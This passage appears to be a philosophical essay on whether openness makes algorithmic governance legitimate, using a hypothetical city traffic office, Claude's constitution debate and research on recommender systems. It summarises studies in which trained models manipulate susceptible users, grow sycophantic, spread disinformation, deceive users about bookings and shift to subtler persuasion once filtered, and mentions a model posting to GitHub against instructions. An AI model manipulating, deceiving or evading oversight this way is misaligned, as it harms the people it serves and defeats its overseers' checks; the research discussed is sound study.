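This seems right, and the transport office could do the same thing. Suppose it offers a discount to key workers, but its database has no category for self-employed carers. A self-employed carer can't get the discount, even though no rule forbids it and no official refuses it, so she has no decision to appeal against. But the objection applies more to Lazar's history than to his conclusion. If lawmakers can also rule invisibly, people have even more reason to insist on publicity and a means of resistance. Jørgensen also accepts that automation makes some things worse, for example because automated censorship depends less on junior officials, who sometimes choose not to enforce a rule.

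Jørgensen would begin with the governed instead of the rulers, by asking what options people need to avoid oppression. This approach covers cases where no one in particular has the power. The carer's clients may all need help at breakfast time, her agency may pay only for time spent in their homes, and the toll may be highest at eight. Together these could ruin her income even if the office had every right to set the toll, and asking who authorised it would not reveal the problem. Jørgensen argues that people should have influence over the rules and surroundings they live in, as well as freedom to act within them, drawing on the philosopher Kukla's work on physical cities.

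### The published city under five constraints

Lazar suggests that the legal standards for fair procedure rest on five constraints that apply to any form of governing power: authorship, transparency, consistency, accountability and resistibility. The published city clearly satisfies only one of them.

It satisfies transparency, since the office publishes its rules, aim, methods and effects online. It fails on authorship, which requires that people know the rules in advance and have a chance to influence them. Residents can complain about a toll after reading about it, which has some value, but no one has to consider their complaints.

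Consistency means treating like cases alike. The published figures help residents check the tolls. They could also use counterfactual explanations, which Lazar recommends. The office could rerun the carer's journey with only her home district changed and see whether the price changes. This test won't catch every inconsistency, because a trained system can often infer a characteristic from others correlated with it. The tailored messages are a harder problem because, as Lazar notes, it becomes unclear what consistency would mean when rulers personalise their control. A reasonable minimum might be that the system can treat people differently only because of facts relevant to traffic. It could then use where the carer is driving but not how easily she feels guilty.

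The office has published the director's name, so residents know whom to blame, but accountability requires that they can act on that knowledge. Since there are no appeals, their best hope is to vote out whoever appoints the director, and the next election may be three years away and mostly about other issues, such as schools. Resistibility is also partial, because residents can gather in the streets, but how far they can refuse to cooperate depends on details such as how the office collects the money.

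Lazar thinks of legitimacy and authority as matters of degree, so he can say that the published city is better than the secret one without accepting that its control is legitimate enough. The authorised city does much better, because its vote gives residents some authorship and its panel makes the office accountable. But the vote authorises only what residents had a chance to know about. If the office began sending tailored messages a year later, the vote would not authorise them, even if the office announced them on the website.

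An AI system can act openly but without authorisation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had posted to the public code-sharing site GitHub against its instructions.

### Access to information and access to reasons

People need to know different things depending on whether they are making the law or living under it. As voters, they need information about what the government does, such as its records, spending and results. When they are subject to a decision, they need reasons that connect it to a law and to the facts of their own case, and they must be able to obtain and understand those reasons.

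An institution can give reasons to the people it affects without being open to the public, and vice versa. A court may exclude the public from a child's trial and still explain its judgment to the people involved. The office in the published city has released a huge amount of information, from which the carer can calculate that the toll was four euros, but it can't give the carer a full set of reasons. Those might be that the council decided to give buses priority on the ring road, that this rule carries out that decision, and that the carer drove across at ten past eight. The office can supply the last two parts, but disclosing more data wouldn't let it supply the first, because no council made such a decision.

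Explanation and authority are closely connected. Lazar argues that people who use computers to govern should be able to produce an audit trail showing who made a decision, who authorised them to make it, and so on back to the public. His example is online copyright. Governments have left much of the enforcement to internet platforms, which are typically not liable for pirated material as long as they promptly block it. The platforms want to avoid liability cheaply, so they predictably block too much. In effect they are rewriting copyright law, and an audit trail would reveal that nobody authorised them to do so.

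A good result is no substitute for reasons of this kind, since the carer can see that traffic is lighter and still not know how the office chose the toll. Lazar adds that a community governs itself less fully if it doesn't know why its representatives act as they do. He compares it to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do very well. She is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were good. The comparison is persuasive about communities that deliberately rely on something mysterious, but most people defer to doctors and engineers without feeling that they have lost control of their lives. Lazar accepts such deference where we can test the results, have reason to trust the experts and share their interests.

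Explaining a system to everyone may also defeat its purpose. If businesses knew exactly how a search engine ranked them, they could game it, and delivery firms might do the same to a traffic system. Lazar agrees that this can sometimes override the demand for an explanation, but he thinks it mostly affects who should receive one. The armed forces don't explain their use of AI to the enemy, but they should explain it, in a secure setting, to elected representatives of the people they act for. Similarly, a city council committee could inspect the parts of the pricing system that drivers would exploit. Lazar doesn't think anyone has to explain the internal workings of a trained model. Sceptics about such models regard this as his weakest point.

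### The dispute over Claude's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has started an argument about how much legitimacy openness can provide. Its standard for judging power is very similar to Lazar's, and openness is only one of its three considerations. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask whether someone is gaining or using power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether the power is subject to checks such as elections, courts and a free press, and whether the person is acting openly.

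In the past, people who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, who could refuse. Askell and colleagues worry that AI could remove this obstacle to tyranny. They want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such projects need and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

In a talk at Yale Law School, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of the document's lead authors, said, speaking only for himself, that publishing it lets the public see and criticise what a company is trying to make its model do. He said it also lets people tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or intended, and choose between AI systems on that basis. He described the passages on concentrated power as partly an attempt to constrain Anthropic. He suggested that documents like this might in future be subject to official democratic processes as well as informal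 criticism.

In the Lawfare article *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, reply that publishing a document does not make an institution legitimate. They credit Anthropic with being clearer about its intentions than many of its rivals, but argue that it has borrowed the prestige of constitutional government without the institutions that justify it. Under a state constitution, different groups write, enforce and interpret the laws. Anthropic does all three, and outsiders have no enforceable rights under the document and no mechanism for challenging it. They ask what a hospital could do if it had built its work around Claude and Anthropic then changed the rules. Its contract might give it some protection, but Anthropic can amend such terms by giving notice.

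Klaassen and Schroeder also think the constitution's reach is narrower than its language suggests. In early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department, which wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI models, while Anthropic's contracts ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. During the dispute, a company spokesperson said that models used by the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Klaassen and Schroeder conclude that Anthropic can modify the constitution, its supposed final authority, for major customers.

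Anthropic disclosed this limit. In the preface, Askell and colleagues say that they wrote the constitution for the company's general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Carlsmith says that a constitution should ideally cover every model, including those a company uses internally, and that this one doesn't. But readers still can't learn from the constitution what rules apply to the excepted models.

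Part of the disagreement is about the word "constitution". Carlsmith thinks that nothing important depends on it, and says that the document may be better understood as a guide to raising the model than as a law for it to follow. A duller title would mostly remove the complaint about borrowed prestige, but not the complaint about who controls the document. By the document's own standard, Anthropic does well on openness and reasonably well on fair methods, since it gained its position largely by selling products that people wanted. It does worst on accountability, because although courts and journalists can scrutinise it as they can any company, no one outside it can reject a change to Claude's values.

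Claude's readiness to refuse doesn't solve this problem, because Anthropic trains it and could presumably train it differently. Publication probably constrains the company better. A company can break a published promise, but critics will notice. Klaassen and Schroeder attack Anthropic for retreating from an earlier commitment to stop developing dangerous models in certain circumstances, which they could do only because the commitment was public. This gives outsiders some influence, though much less than a right to challenge the change would. When Anthropic published the first version of the constitution, Lazar called it a positive step but complained that it remained unclear how Claude applied it. By his standards, the new version is also a step towards legitimacy, but the company would still need some form of authorisation from the people it affects.

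### Whether companies owe what states owe

Lazar accepts that the standards should depend on the stakes, and that the stakes are currently lower for technology companies than for states. States can take your property, imprison you and send you to war, and they are hard to leave, while Anthropic can close your account. He also thinks that companies that govern people owe them more than companies that merely influence them. A platform that blocks copyright infringement governs its users because it is enforcing a norm between them, while a platform that shows them targeted advertisements is only trying to sell them things.

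Lazar argues that consent means little when other people's choices will impose the same burdens on you whatever you decide. This is a problem for the usual reply that users agree to a company's terms and can leave if they dislike them. Suppose most drivers in the city use a private navigation app, and it starts sending them down the carer's street. She can delete the app if she dislikes its directions, but that won't get rid of the traffic outside her house, because everyone else still has it. Lazar adds that staying with a company gives it authority only if there is a reasonable alternative, so a choice between two badly run apps gives neither of them authority. Even a good rival wouldn't help much, since a bad company could then excuse itself by saying its users were free to leave.

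A more promising reply is that democratic states can regulate companies. If the city council sets rules for navigation apps, and this one follows them, it seems to get its authority from the voters. Lazar thinks this reply only partly succeeds. Many platforms govern people in countries whose legislatures had no part in making the rules. Even when users did elect the legislature, he thinks they have reason to want a more direct say over a company that governs much of their lives. He compares this to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's criticism of employers, whose power over their workers she finds objectionable even though employment law permits it.

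Lazar may be asking too much here. A small chess website governs its members when it bans cheats, but nobody thinks the members should elect its owner. Lazar can explain this by the low stakes, but that explanation also limits what he can demand of larger companies. If a company's power is less serious than a state's, regulation by an elected legislature, publicity and an independent appeal may be enough for users who can vote for that legislature. His argument strongly supports duties of publicity and contestability for any company that governs people on a large scale, but it gives less support to requiring that users authorise the company directly. That requirement would become more plausible if companies came to run as much of people's lives as he expects.

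## The objection that hidden optimisation defeats transparency

Lazar wants people with power to explain how they use it, which assumes that they know. In the unexplained city they don't, since even the engineers can't tell what strategy the system is using. Sceptics about trained systems expect this to be common. They worry about hidden optimisation, where a system uses methods or pursues aims that its published description does not reveal. If they are right, an office could publish everything it knows and still not tell residents how it is steering them.

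### Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability

People may fail to understand a computer system because it is secret, complex or inscrutable, and publishing its details removes only the secrecy. Northpointe treats the workings of COMPAS as its intellectual property. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it would not disclose the training data or the number of parameters (the internal numbers that store what a model has learned). Both companies have the missing information and could publish it.

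A system remains complex after its developer publishes information about it. OpenAI also released a 100-page technical paper on GPT-4 and a 60-page document about its risks. Lazar found these valuable, but he points out that any particular output could be caused by the training data, one of several stages of training, or the filters and other software around the finished model. No one person can keep track of all this. A team of specialists might manage by dividing the work, so complexity is partly a problem of staff and money, but more documents won't help the carer.

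When a system is inscrutable, nobody can explain its output. A large model relies on billions of relations among variables, and a tiny change in an input may change its output sharply. Its developers understand how training works in general, but in a particular case they mostly add data and computing power, adjust some settings and see whether the results improve. If the office published every parameter of the traffic system online, the carer would have a list of several billion numbers that the engineers can't interpret either.

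### Three things people call the aim

When an office can't explain how its system works and states the system's aim instead, "the aim" can mean three different things. It can mean the published objective (what the operator says the system is for), the training signal (the measurement that training rewards), or what the trained system in fact pursues.

Suppose the office sincerely says it wants less delay. It has sensors only on the main roads, so it trains the system to reduce the delay those sensors record. The system learns to push cars into side streets, where delay isn't recorded. If the carer asked about the system's aim, the office would truthfully describe its own aim, not the one the system had learned.

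OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from published principles, the Model Spec, and teaches its models to apply them partly through users' ratings. The company admits that in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* adds that the update introduced an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes may have combined to cause the problem. The company said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison 2025). Readers could have studied the Model Spec closely without foreseeing this, because a statement of principles doesn't show how much weight training gives to a thumbs-up.

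Publishing the training signal would have helped, but it wouldn't establish what a system pursues, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and several different behaviours may do so.

### A feed that gains by changing its user

Suppose a news feed shows a user one item at a time, and its operator truthfully announces that the feed maximises clicks. A user with mild opinions clicks on varied items 60% of the time and on partisan items 50% of the time. But each partisan item such a user sees has a 30% chance of making them strongly partisan, and strong partisans click on partisan items 90% of the time.

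If training rewards the system only for the next click, it should show a mild user varied items, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. Now suppose training rewards the total number of clicks over ten items. Varied items would bring in 6 clicks on average. If the feed shows only partisan items, the chance that the user is still mild when item number *t* appears is 0.7^(*t*−1), so the expected number of clicks on that item is

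0.5 × 0.7^(*t*−1) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.7^(*t*−1)) = 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.7^(*t*−1).

Adding this up over ten items gives about 7.7 clicks.

| Items shown | Expected clicks, all varied | Expected clicks, all partisan | Chance that partisan items have made the user strongly partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 51% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 66% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 83% |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.70 | 97% |

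The partisan strategy gets slightly fewer clicks at first but is ahead by the third item. The system can learn it without instructions to make anyone partisan or any concept of a partisan, because it only has to detect that some sequences of items get more clicks than others. The published objective is the same whether training counts results over a shorter or longer period, called the horizon, but only the longer horizon rewards changing the user.

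A defender of openness could reply that the operator should publish the horizon too. This would help, because a regulator who read "ten items" would know what to ask about. But a horizon isn't always a number that somebody chose, and the regulator would also need to know about the 30% chance, which in real life nobody writes down in advance.

### Incentives that a training method can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how a system can start to act on a longer horizon than the one its designers gave it. They studied systems that can improve their performance by changing the people or conditions they deal with. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if the system learns as though it weren't there, and revealed if the system would learn the behaviour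 given enough training and capacity. Such an incentive is hidden from the learning system, whereas hidden optimisation is hidden from the public. In the feed example, the incentive to create partisans is always present, but it is hidden from the system when only the next click counts and revealed when the next ten count.

In one of their tests, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set each program to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. Then they added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the points were the same and each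 program still counted only the current round. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice a system makes now to change its later circumstances, whether or not that change is good.

Part of the explanation is that selection favours programs that are doing well because of what they did earlier, which amounts to a longer horizon. But programs also cooperated when selection took place after every round, and one standard learning method with no selection cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues think such programs pick up a correlation between cooperating and benefiting, because a program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and so tends to be receiving the benefit.

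They then simulated a news feed in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. Population-based training made the feed better at predicting clicks, but it also changed users' interests more. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed users more than equally accurate systems trained without it. The researchers built the simulation so that articles would change readers, so it can't show how much real feeds do this. As a remedy, they rotated the programs through separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier sacrifice. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

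Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only a system's ends, and that the choice of learning method helps determine its means. Suppose the transport office runs twenty versions of its system, each set to minimise delay over the next hour, and every month keeps the versions with the best record. This selection could favour a version whose messages gradually persuade carers to give up their clients across the river, since people who stay at home don't cause delays. The office's description of each version would still be true. If the office also published its selection procedure, an expert might suspect this effect but would have to investigate to find out whether it had happened.

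*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared systems with short and long horizons, again with simulated users. The long-horizon system got more engagement, scoring 7.49 against 5.71. But when the same items were judged by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the short-horizon system 1.99. The long-horizon system had engaged people with items that would have been worth nothing to them at the beginning. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, and they say that not every real setting is like this. But the short-horizon system also moved users' preferences in the same direction, though less far, so an operator's promise to optimise only for the next click doesn't guarantee that the system will leave people's preferences alone.

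### Susceptible users

A system that learns which people are easier to exploit can look harmless to everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a language model that its makers had already trained to be safe and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to it as they would to a therapist about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging them, it learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

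The researchers had given the susceptible users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible, but report that the effect didn't depend on this. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If an operator published these scores, a thousand typical conversations and the fact that it trains on user ratings, a reader would probably conclude that the model was fine.

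This happened with training that looked only one or two exchanges ahead. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, which did not significantly increase the harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. So far, the evidence doesn't support treating the long horizon as the whole problem. Even a short horizon is enough if a system can gain by getting approval from someone who shouldn't have given it.

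### Ratings, competition and longer horizons since 2025

All of these experiments relied on simulated people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with an AI model and users' ratings of them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations flagged as having the potential to disempower them by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when a conversation had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, but above average when it had distorted their picture of reality. This may be because people can regret what they did but can't easily notice that they have come to believe something false. The evidence is limited, since each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, it suggests that a system trained on such ratings could learn to mislead people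 without anyone intending it.

Competition may have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour in each model, and nine of the ten measurements got worse, even though the models had been told to stay truthful. Some of the percentage increases are large because the starting rates were low. The share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou also tested one trained model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 cases. An operator who published the instruction to stay truthful would have described it accurately without revealing how the trained models behaved.

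After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Several 2026 papers recommend something similar. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around people's well-being, says that asking raters to choose the better of two answers based on a single session rewards agreement and reassurance over what is good for people later. It cites a widely reported case in which a chatbot kept giving a user a sense of progress and urgency while his sleep and eating deteriorated over several days. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes measuring slow effects, such as people losing skills, and using the measurements as rewards or constraints in training.

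These proposals are sensible responses to the harm that short-term ratings do, but they also reward systems for their effects over a longer period. Rewarding a system for people's satisfaction next year encourages it to help them in ways they will come to appreciate. It also encourages the system to change what they appreciate, because it will have had a year to influence them before they give their rating. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes this risk as preference laundering, in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want and it then appears to be serving them.

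*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that the image-sharing platform Pinterest already uses rewards for long-term engagement and for keeping users, including a reward when people take up uses beyond their established interests. Trials on the live platform showed consistent improvements in those measures. These results don't show that Pinterest manipulates anyone, and someone who came for recipes may be glad to discover woodworking. But although its engineers have openly described their objective, nobody could tell from that description alone whether the system introduces people to things they would have liked anyway or makes them easier to please.

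### The argument from condition C

Sceptics can also argue against openness without relying on an experiment. In *Hacking humans*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2017) distinguished ways an AI system might take control of a person, from getting them to do one specific thing to overwhelming their independence altogether. In the comments, a reader asked when it would be bad for an AI to change people's minds, given that universities do it all the time. Armstrong replied that if an AI can convince any human of any belief while meeting some condition C, C is not enough to constrain the AI's power, and the process is unlikely to lead people to the truth.

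He was thinking about methods of persuasion. An AI that used only calm conversation might still be able to change people as much as brainwashing does. But the argument has the same form with openness in the place of C:

1. Suppose a system could bring anyone to believe anything while its operator was completely open about it.
2. Then openness would not rule out any belief that the operator might want people to have.
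3. So openness would not limit the operator's power over what people believe.

This argument is valid, but nobody has shown that such a system exists. It may be impossible if telling people about an influence makes enough of them resist it. But Armstrong notes that his test is sufficient, not necessary, so a condition might be inadequate even if there were some claims the AI could not convince people of under it. For example, if the transport office's system could openly persuade most residents to support whichever of three toll plans the director preferred, openness would not limit the director's power over that decision.

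A defender may say that openness was never supposed to limit power by itself, only to let residents use their votes and appeals. This is a good answer to the claim that openness is worthless. But votes and appeals could also take the place of C. If the system can persuade residents that the director deserves another term, the election doesn't constrain the director much either. The argument therefore threatens every safeguard that depends on the judgement of the people being persuaded, including those that Lazar adds to openness. It gives some support to limits that work whatever residents believe, such as a ban on tailored messages.

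Other readers of the post objected that charismatic people and political movements have always changed minds, so an AI doing it is nothing special. Armstrong answered that we judge human methods partly by how well they work. We accept a quiet twenty-minute talk but not twenty days of repeating the same thing to someone who isn't allowed to sleep. An AI's quiet talk might be as effective as those twenty days. When pressed, he agreed that effectiveness isn't the only thing that makes persuasion objectionable. Philosophers disagree about whether any clear line separates good influence from bad.

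### What citizens need to check

Lazar thinks citizens don't need a technical explanation of the trained model to check whether power over them is legitimate, as long as they get other kinds of explanation.

Citizens need to know what rules a system applies. Australia's Robodebt system sent out thousands of debt notices for supposedly overpaid benefits, and many were wrong. A class action revealed that the system had been averaging people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied, and nobody had to interpret a neural network to discover this. Citizens also need to know what evidence a system uses, because some data shouldn't count even if it improves predictions. Lazar's examples are browsing history in credit decisions and the photographs that Clearview AI took from the internet without permission to train its face recognition system.

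They also need to know whether decisions are robust. If a trivial change in the input would have reversed a decision, or an equally accurate model would have decided the other way, chance determined the outcome for the person affected. Together with the audit trail that shows who authorised whom, these explanations would expose much bad government by computer. Lazar thinks that operators could use existing technology to provide them if they wanted to.

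The feed in the worked example could still pass these checks. Its rule is to show whatever will get the most clicks, its evidence is a record of past clicks, its choices might be stable, and an elected council might have approved it. Lazar partly answers this objection by also asking that explanations show a system is responding to features that matter, and that developers build models that make this visible where they can. He admits that relying on models that even scientists don't understand is in tension with a community's control over its own affairs. His answer works well for systems that decide who gets a visa or owes a debt, where the harm lies in the decision, but less well for systems that steer people over months, because the harm may lie in a pattern that no single decision reveals.

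### Opaque officials

Lazar also considers an objection that he associates with John Zerilli and colleagues. We never really know why human officials decide as they do, and their explanations are often after-the-fact rationalisations. So if legitimate power requires explanation, human government fails the test too.

Lazar thinks this is too gloomy about people's ability to reason. He adds that an institution can explain a decision without looking into anyone's mind, by showing the procedure it followed, the evidence it used, the grounds it gave and whether it treated similar cases alike. An algorithm's operators can often do the same. This is convincing as a defence of explanation, and it also counts against rejecting trained systems merely because nobody can see inside them.

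But people know a lot about human motives in general and have designed institutions with them in mind. A town doesn't need to read a judge's thoughts to see that it shouldn't pay him for each conviction. Citizens know much less about what a trained system might discover, so they find it harder to guess which rewards are dangerous. An official who bullies gullible applicants also works in only one office at a time, where a colleague may notice. The transport system could find the most suggestible 2% of half a million residents and mistreat all 10,000 in the same way on the same evening.

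The comparison with officials also suggests a practical remedy. If operators can't find out what a system is pursuing from audits or the model's own explanations, they can still avoid rewarding it for things that would give it an incentive to manipulate people. Krueger and colleagues recommend this, though their results show that such an incentive can return after an apparently harmless change in training.

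### Publishing effects instead of strategies

The best reply to the sceptics is that an operator may be able to publish what a system does to people even when nobody can explain how it does it. In the worked example, the operator could show a random group of users only varied items and compare them with everyone else. After ten partisan items, about 97% of the originally mild users would have become strong partisans, while none of the users shown varied items would have. A regulator could act on that figure without understanding the model.

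Carroll and colleagues propose estimating such effects before deployment. They trained a second model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then compared the predicted preferences with users' initial preferences and with those users would have developed if they had seen random items. When they penalised the long-horizon system for moving people away from these two baselines, its score by users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The predictions also ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems in the right order. However, they overestimated the unpenalised system's score by users' initial preferences, giving 1.28 instead of −0.08, so publishing the forecast would have made a dangerous system look fairly harmless.

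*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would use measurements like these to limit how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over a period. Both limits are relative to how the preferences would have developed under a baseline system. If the limit on a single step were ten percentage points in the chance of becoming strongly partisan, the feed could not show a mild user even one partisan item, whatever its horizon. That might be too strict, since some people want to read partisan articles, and Krueger and colleagues point out that we shouldn't prevent changes of mind that result from good arguments. Someone also has to choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right choice depends on people's culture and stage of development.

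Averages can conceal who is affected. If 2% of residents get messages that prey on their guilt, a survey of the whole city may still show that most residents like the messages. The office should publish effects for separate groups, but the susceptible residents may not form a group anyone has thought to measure. To find them, the office would have to look for the people whose behaviour changed most and then find out what they had in common.

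A measure may also become less reliable once training uses it. Williams and colleagues tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one setting, the chatbot had learned to tell users that their ticket bookings had gone through when they hadn't. The filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, which was harder to detect. This is a reason to be cautious about the proposal in *Long-term Measurements* to use long-term measures as rewards. An operator that adopts this proposal should keep some other measures out of training to check whether people are better off.

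Even a crude figure for a system's effects may be useful to people who can leave it. In the mathematical model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user whose opinions have drifted can return to their original view by gradually using the feed less, but this leads them to give up the platform altogether. Such a user needs to know only that the feed is changing people, not how. The carer can't stop using the roads, so she depends on someone else to act on the figures.

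In the unexplained city, publishing the messages' effects could give the public a way to control the scheme. Suppose the office compared districts that get the Sunday messages with districts that don't, and found that carers in the first group were dropping a fifth of their clients. Residents could demand an end to the messages even though nobody knew why they worked. But publication would do much less to help the carer judge for herself. When she reads her message on Sunday evening, she may know that messages like it lead people to give up clients and still not know which of her reasons for staying at home on Monday are her own.

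## Two views on which openness is not what matters

If residents can use a scheme's published effects without any explanation of how it works, perhaps only the effects matter. Some philosophers judge power by its results and value openness only when it improves them. Others think that certain kinds of control wrong the people subject to them, no matter how good the results are or how open the controller is. These views conflict, but on both of them, what the city publishes on its website does little to determine whether its control is legitimate.

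### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it directs. It has authority over someone if following its instructions, rather than her own judgement, would help her act better on the reasons she already has. The carer has reasons to reach her clients on time, save petrol and keep out of the way of ambulances. She can see the car in front of her, while the transport office can see every road in the city. If its directions would get her to her eight clients with less delay and less harm to others, the office has authority over her choice of route.

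The office must base its instructions on reasons that apply to her, so it may not send her past the shops of the mayor's donors just to bring them business. She should also follow its instructions instead of weighing those reasons herself. If she overrules the office whenever she feels sure of herself, she will make mistakes it could have prevented. The matter must also be one where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people don't mind if an office works out their quickest route to the bridge, but they would object if it chose their spouse, even if it chose well.

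Authority of this kind varies from person to person. A taxi driver who has worked the same streets for thirty years might do better using his own judgment, so the office would have less authority over him. This seems to be a problem for traffic rules, which often work only if everyone follows them. Raz can answer that the taxi driver also has reason to fit in with other people's plans.

The office doesn't have to win a vote to meet these conditions, and Raz thought that democracy's legitimacy also depends on sound decisions. But he required that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Placani (2021) considers this a crucial part of his account and sees good reasons to doubt that authorities can satisfy it. This requirement is still much weaker than Lazar's publicity requirement. The carer would need good evidence that the office's directions work for people like her,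 which a record of past trips might provide. She wouldn't need to know who approved the scheme or how the system reached its answers.

### Judging governments by their results

Richard Arneson (2003), in *Debate*, applies a similar standard to whole systems of government. He agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* describes this instrumentalist view as holding that equal political power is necessary for legitimacy only if it contributes to better outcomes.

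A good argument for this view is that a vote gives each resident a little power over everyone else on the road, and it is hard to see why people should have that power if they will use it to make others worse off. The view also supports unaccountable rule less than it seems to. A director who answers to nobody may cut the carer's trip to 20 minutes this year, but the next director may be incompetent or corrupt. Elections, appeals and published figures help residents notice that and act on it, so an instrumentalist will usually want all three.

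Instrumentalists need a standard of good outcomes that doesn't depend on the procedure. The instrumentalists Arneson and Steven Wall appeal to an ideal of equal distribution. The city would have to decide whether saving the average driver five minutes is worth adding two minutes to the trips of people on the night bus. There may be a right answer, as instrumentalists believe, but residents disagree about what it is. Whoever runs the office will act on their own opinion, and residents who think that opinion is wrong have no protection unless somebody can check the office.

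### Proven accuracy in medicine

People already accept unexplained results in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors have also done a lot of harm by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when our knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate program because doctors can understand it, some patients' health will suffer.

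London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than other models, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Fewer of them die because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care. Some researchers took this as a reason to prefer simpler models whose mistakes doctors could see and correct. London replies that the network's predictions were right for asthmatics under normal treatment, and that the mistake would be to use them to decide who needs intensive care, which is a different question.

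So London wants regulators to approve a system only for the specific tasks on which developers have tested it, and to keep checking it afterwards. He argues that this also protects patients from domination, because nobody can then use the system as a cover for imposing arbitrary preferences. The unexplained city can reasonably defend its signals on these grounds if the office has tested them properly. But the office would need separate evidence that the system's messages are good for carers, even if tests have shown that it shortens trips.

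Accuracy and explanation don't always conflict. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

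### Explaining yourself to outsiders

Openness may also make results worse. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that experts often have reasons that outsiders can't assess. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance from the combination of a baby's skin, movements and gaze that it needs help, but she may not be able to explain why in a way a layperson could check. If experts have to justify themselves to the public, they come under pressure to act only on reasons the public can follow, and they lose some of the benefit of their training.

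Nguyen thinks experts may respond to demands for openness by acting as before and inventing an acceptable reason. If outsiders can check their claims, experts may have to limit themselves to options they can justify publicly. In the worst case, they start basing their decisions on the public reasons. Members of Congress, for example, attacked the US National Endowment for the Arts because plays it had funded made little money at the box office. A funder in that position could rule out plays that won't sell and pick the best of the rest, which would be a modest loss. Choosing plays for their ticket sales would be much worse.

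One of his examples suggests a problem with trying to control a trained system by publishing its effects. The US State Department rates countries' efforts against sex trafficking by the number of arrests and convictions. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry criticised this measure because a country that reduces trafficking by relieving poverty will convict fewer traffickers and so appear to be failing. Similarly, if the transport office publishes average trip times, its engineers may stop holding the lights for slow walkers outside a nursing home, since an easier crossing doesn't show up in the figures. Inspection by engineers from another city would distort their work less, but it wouldn't reassure a resident who distrusts traffic engineers in general.

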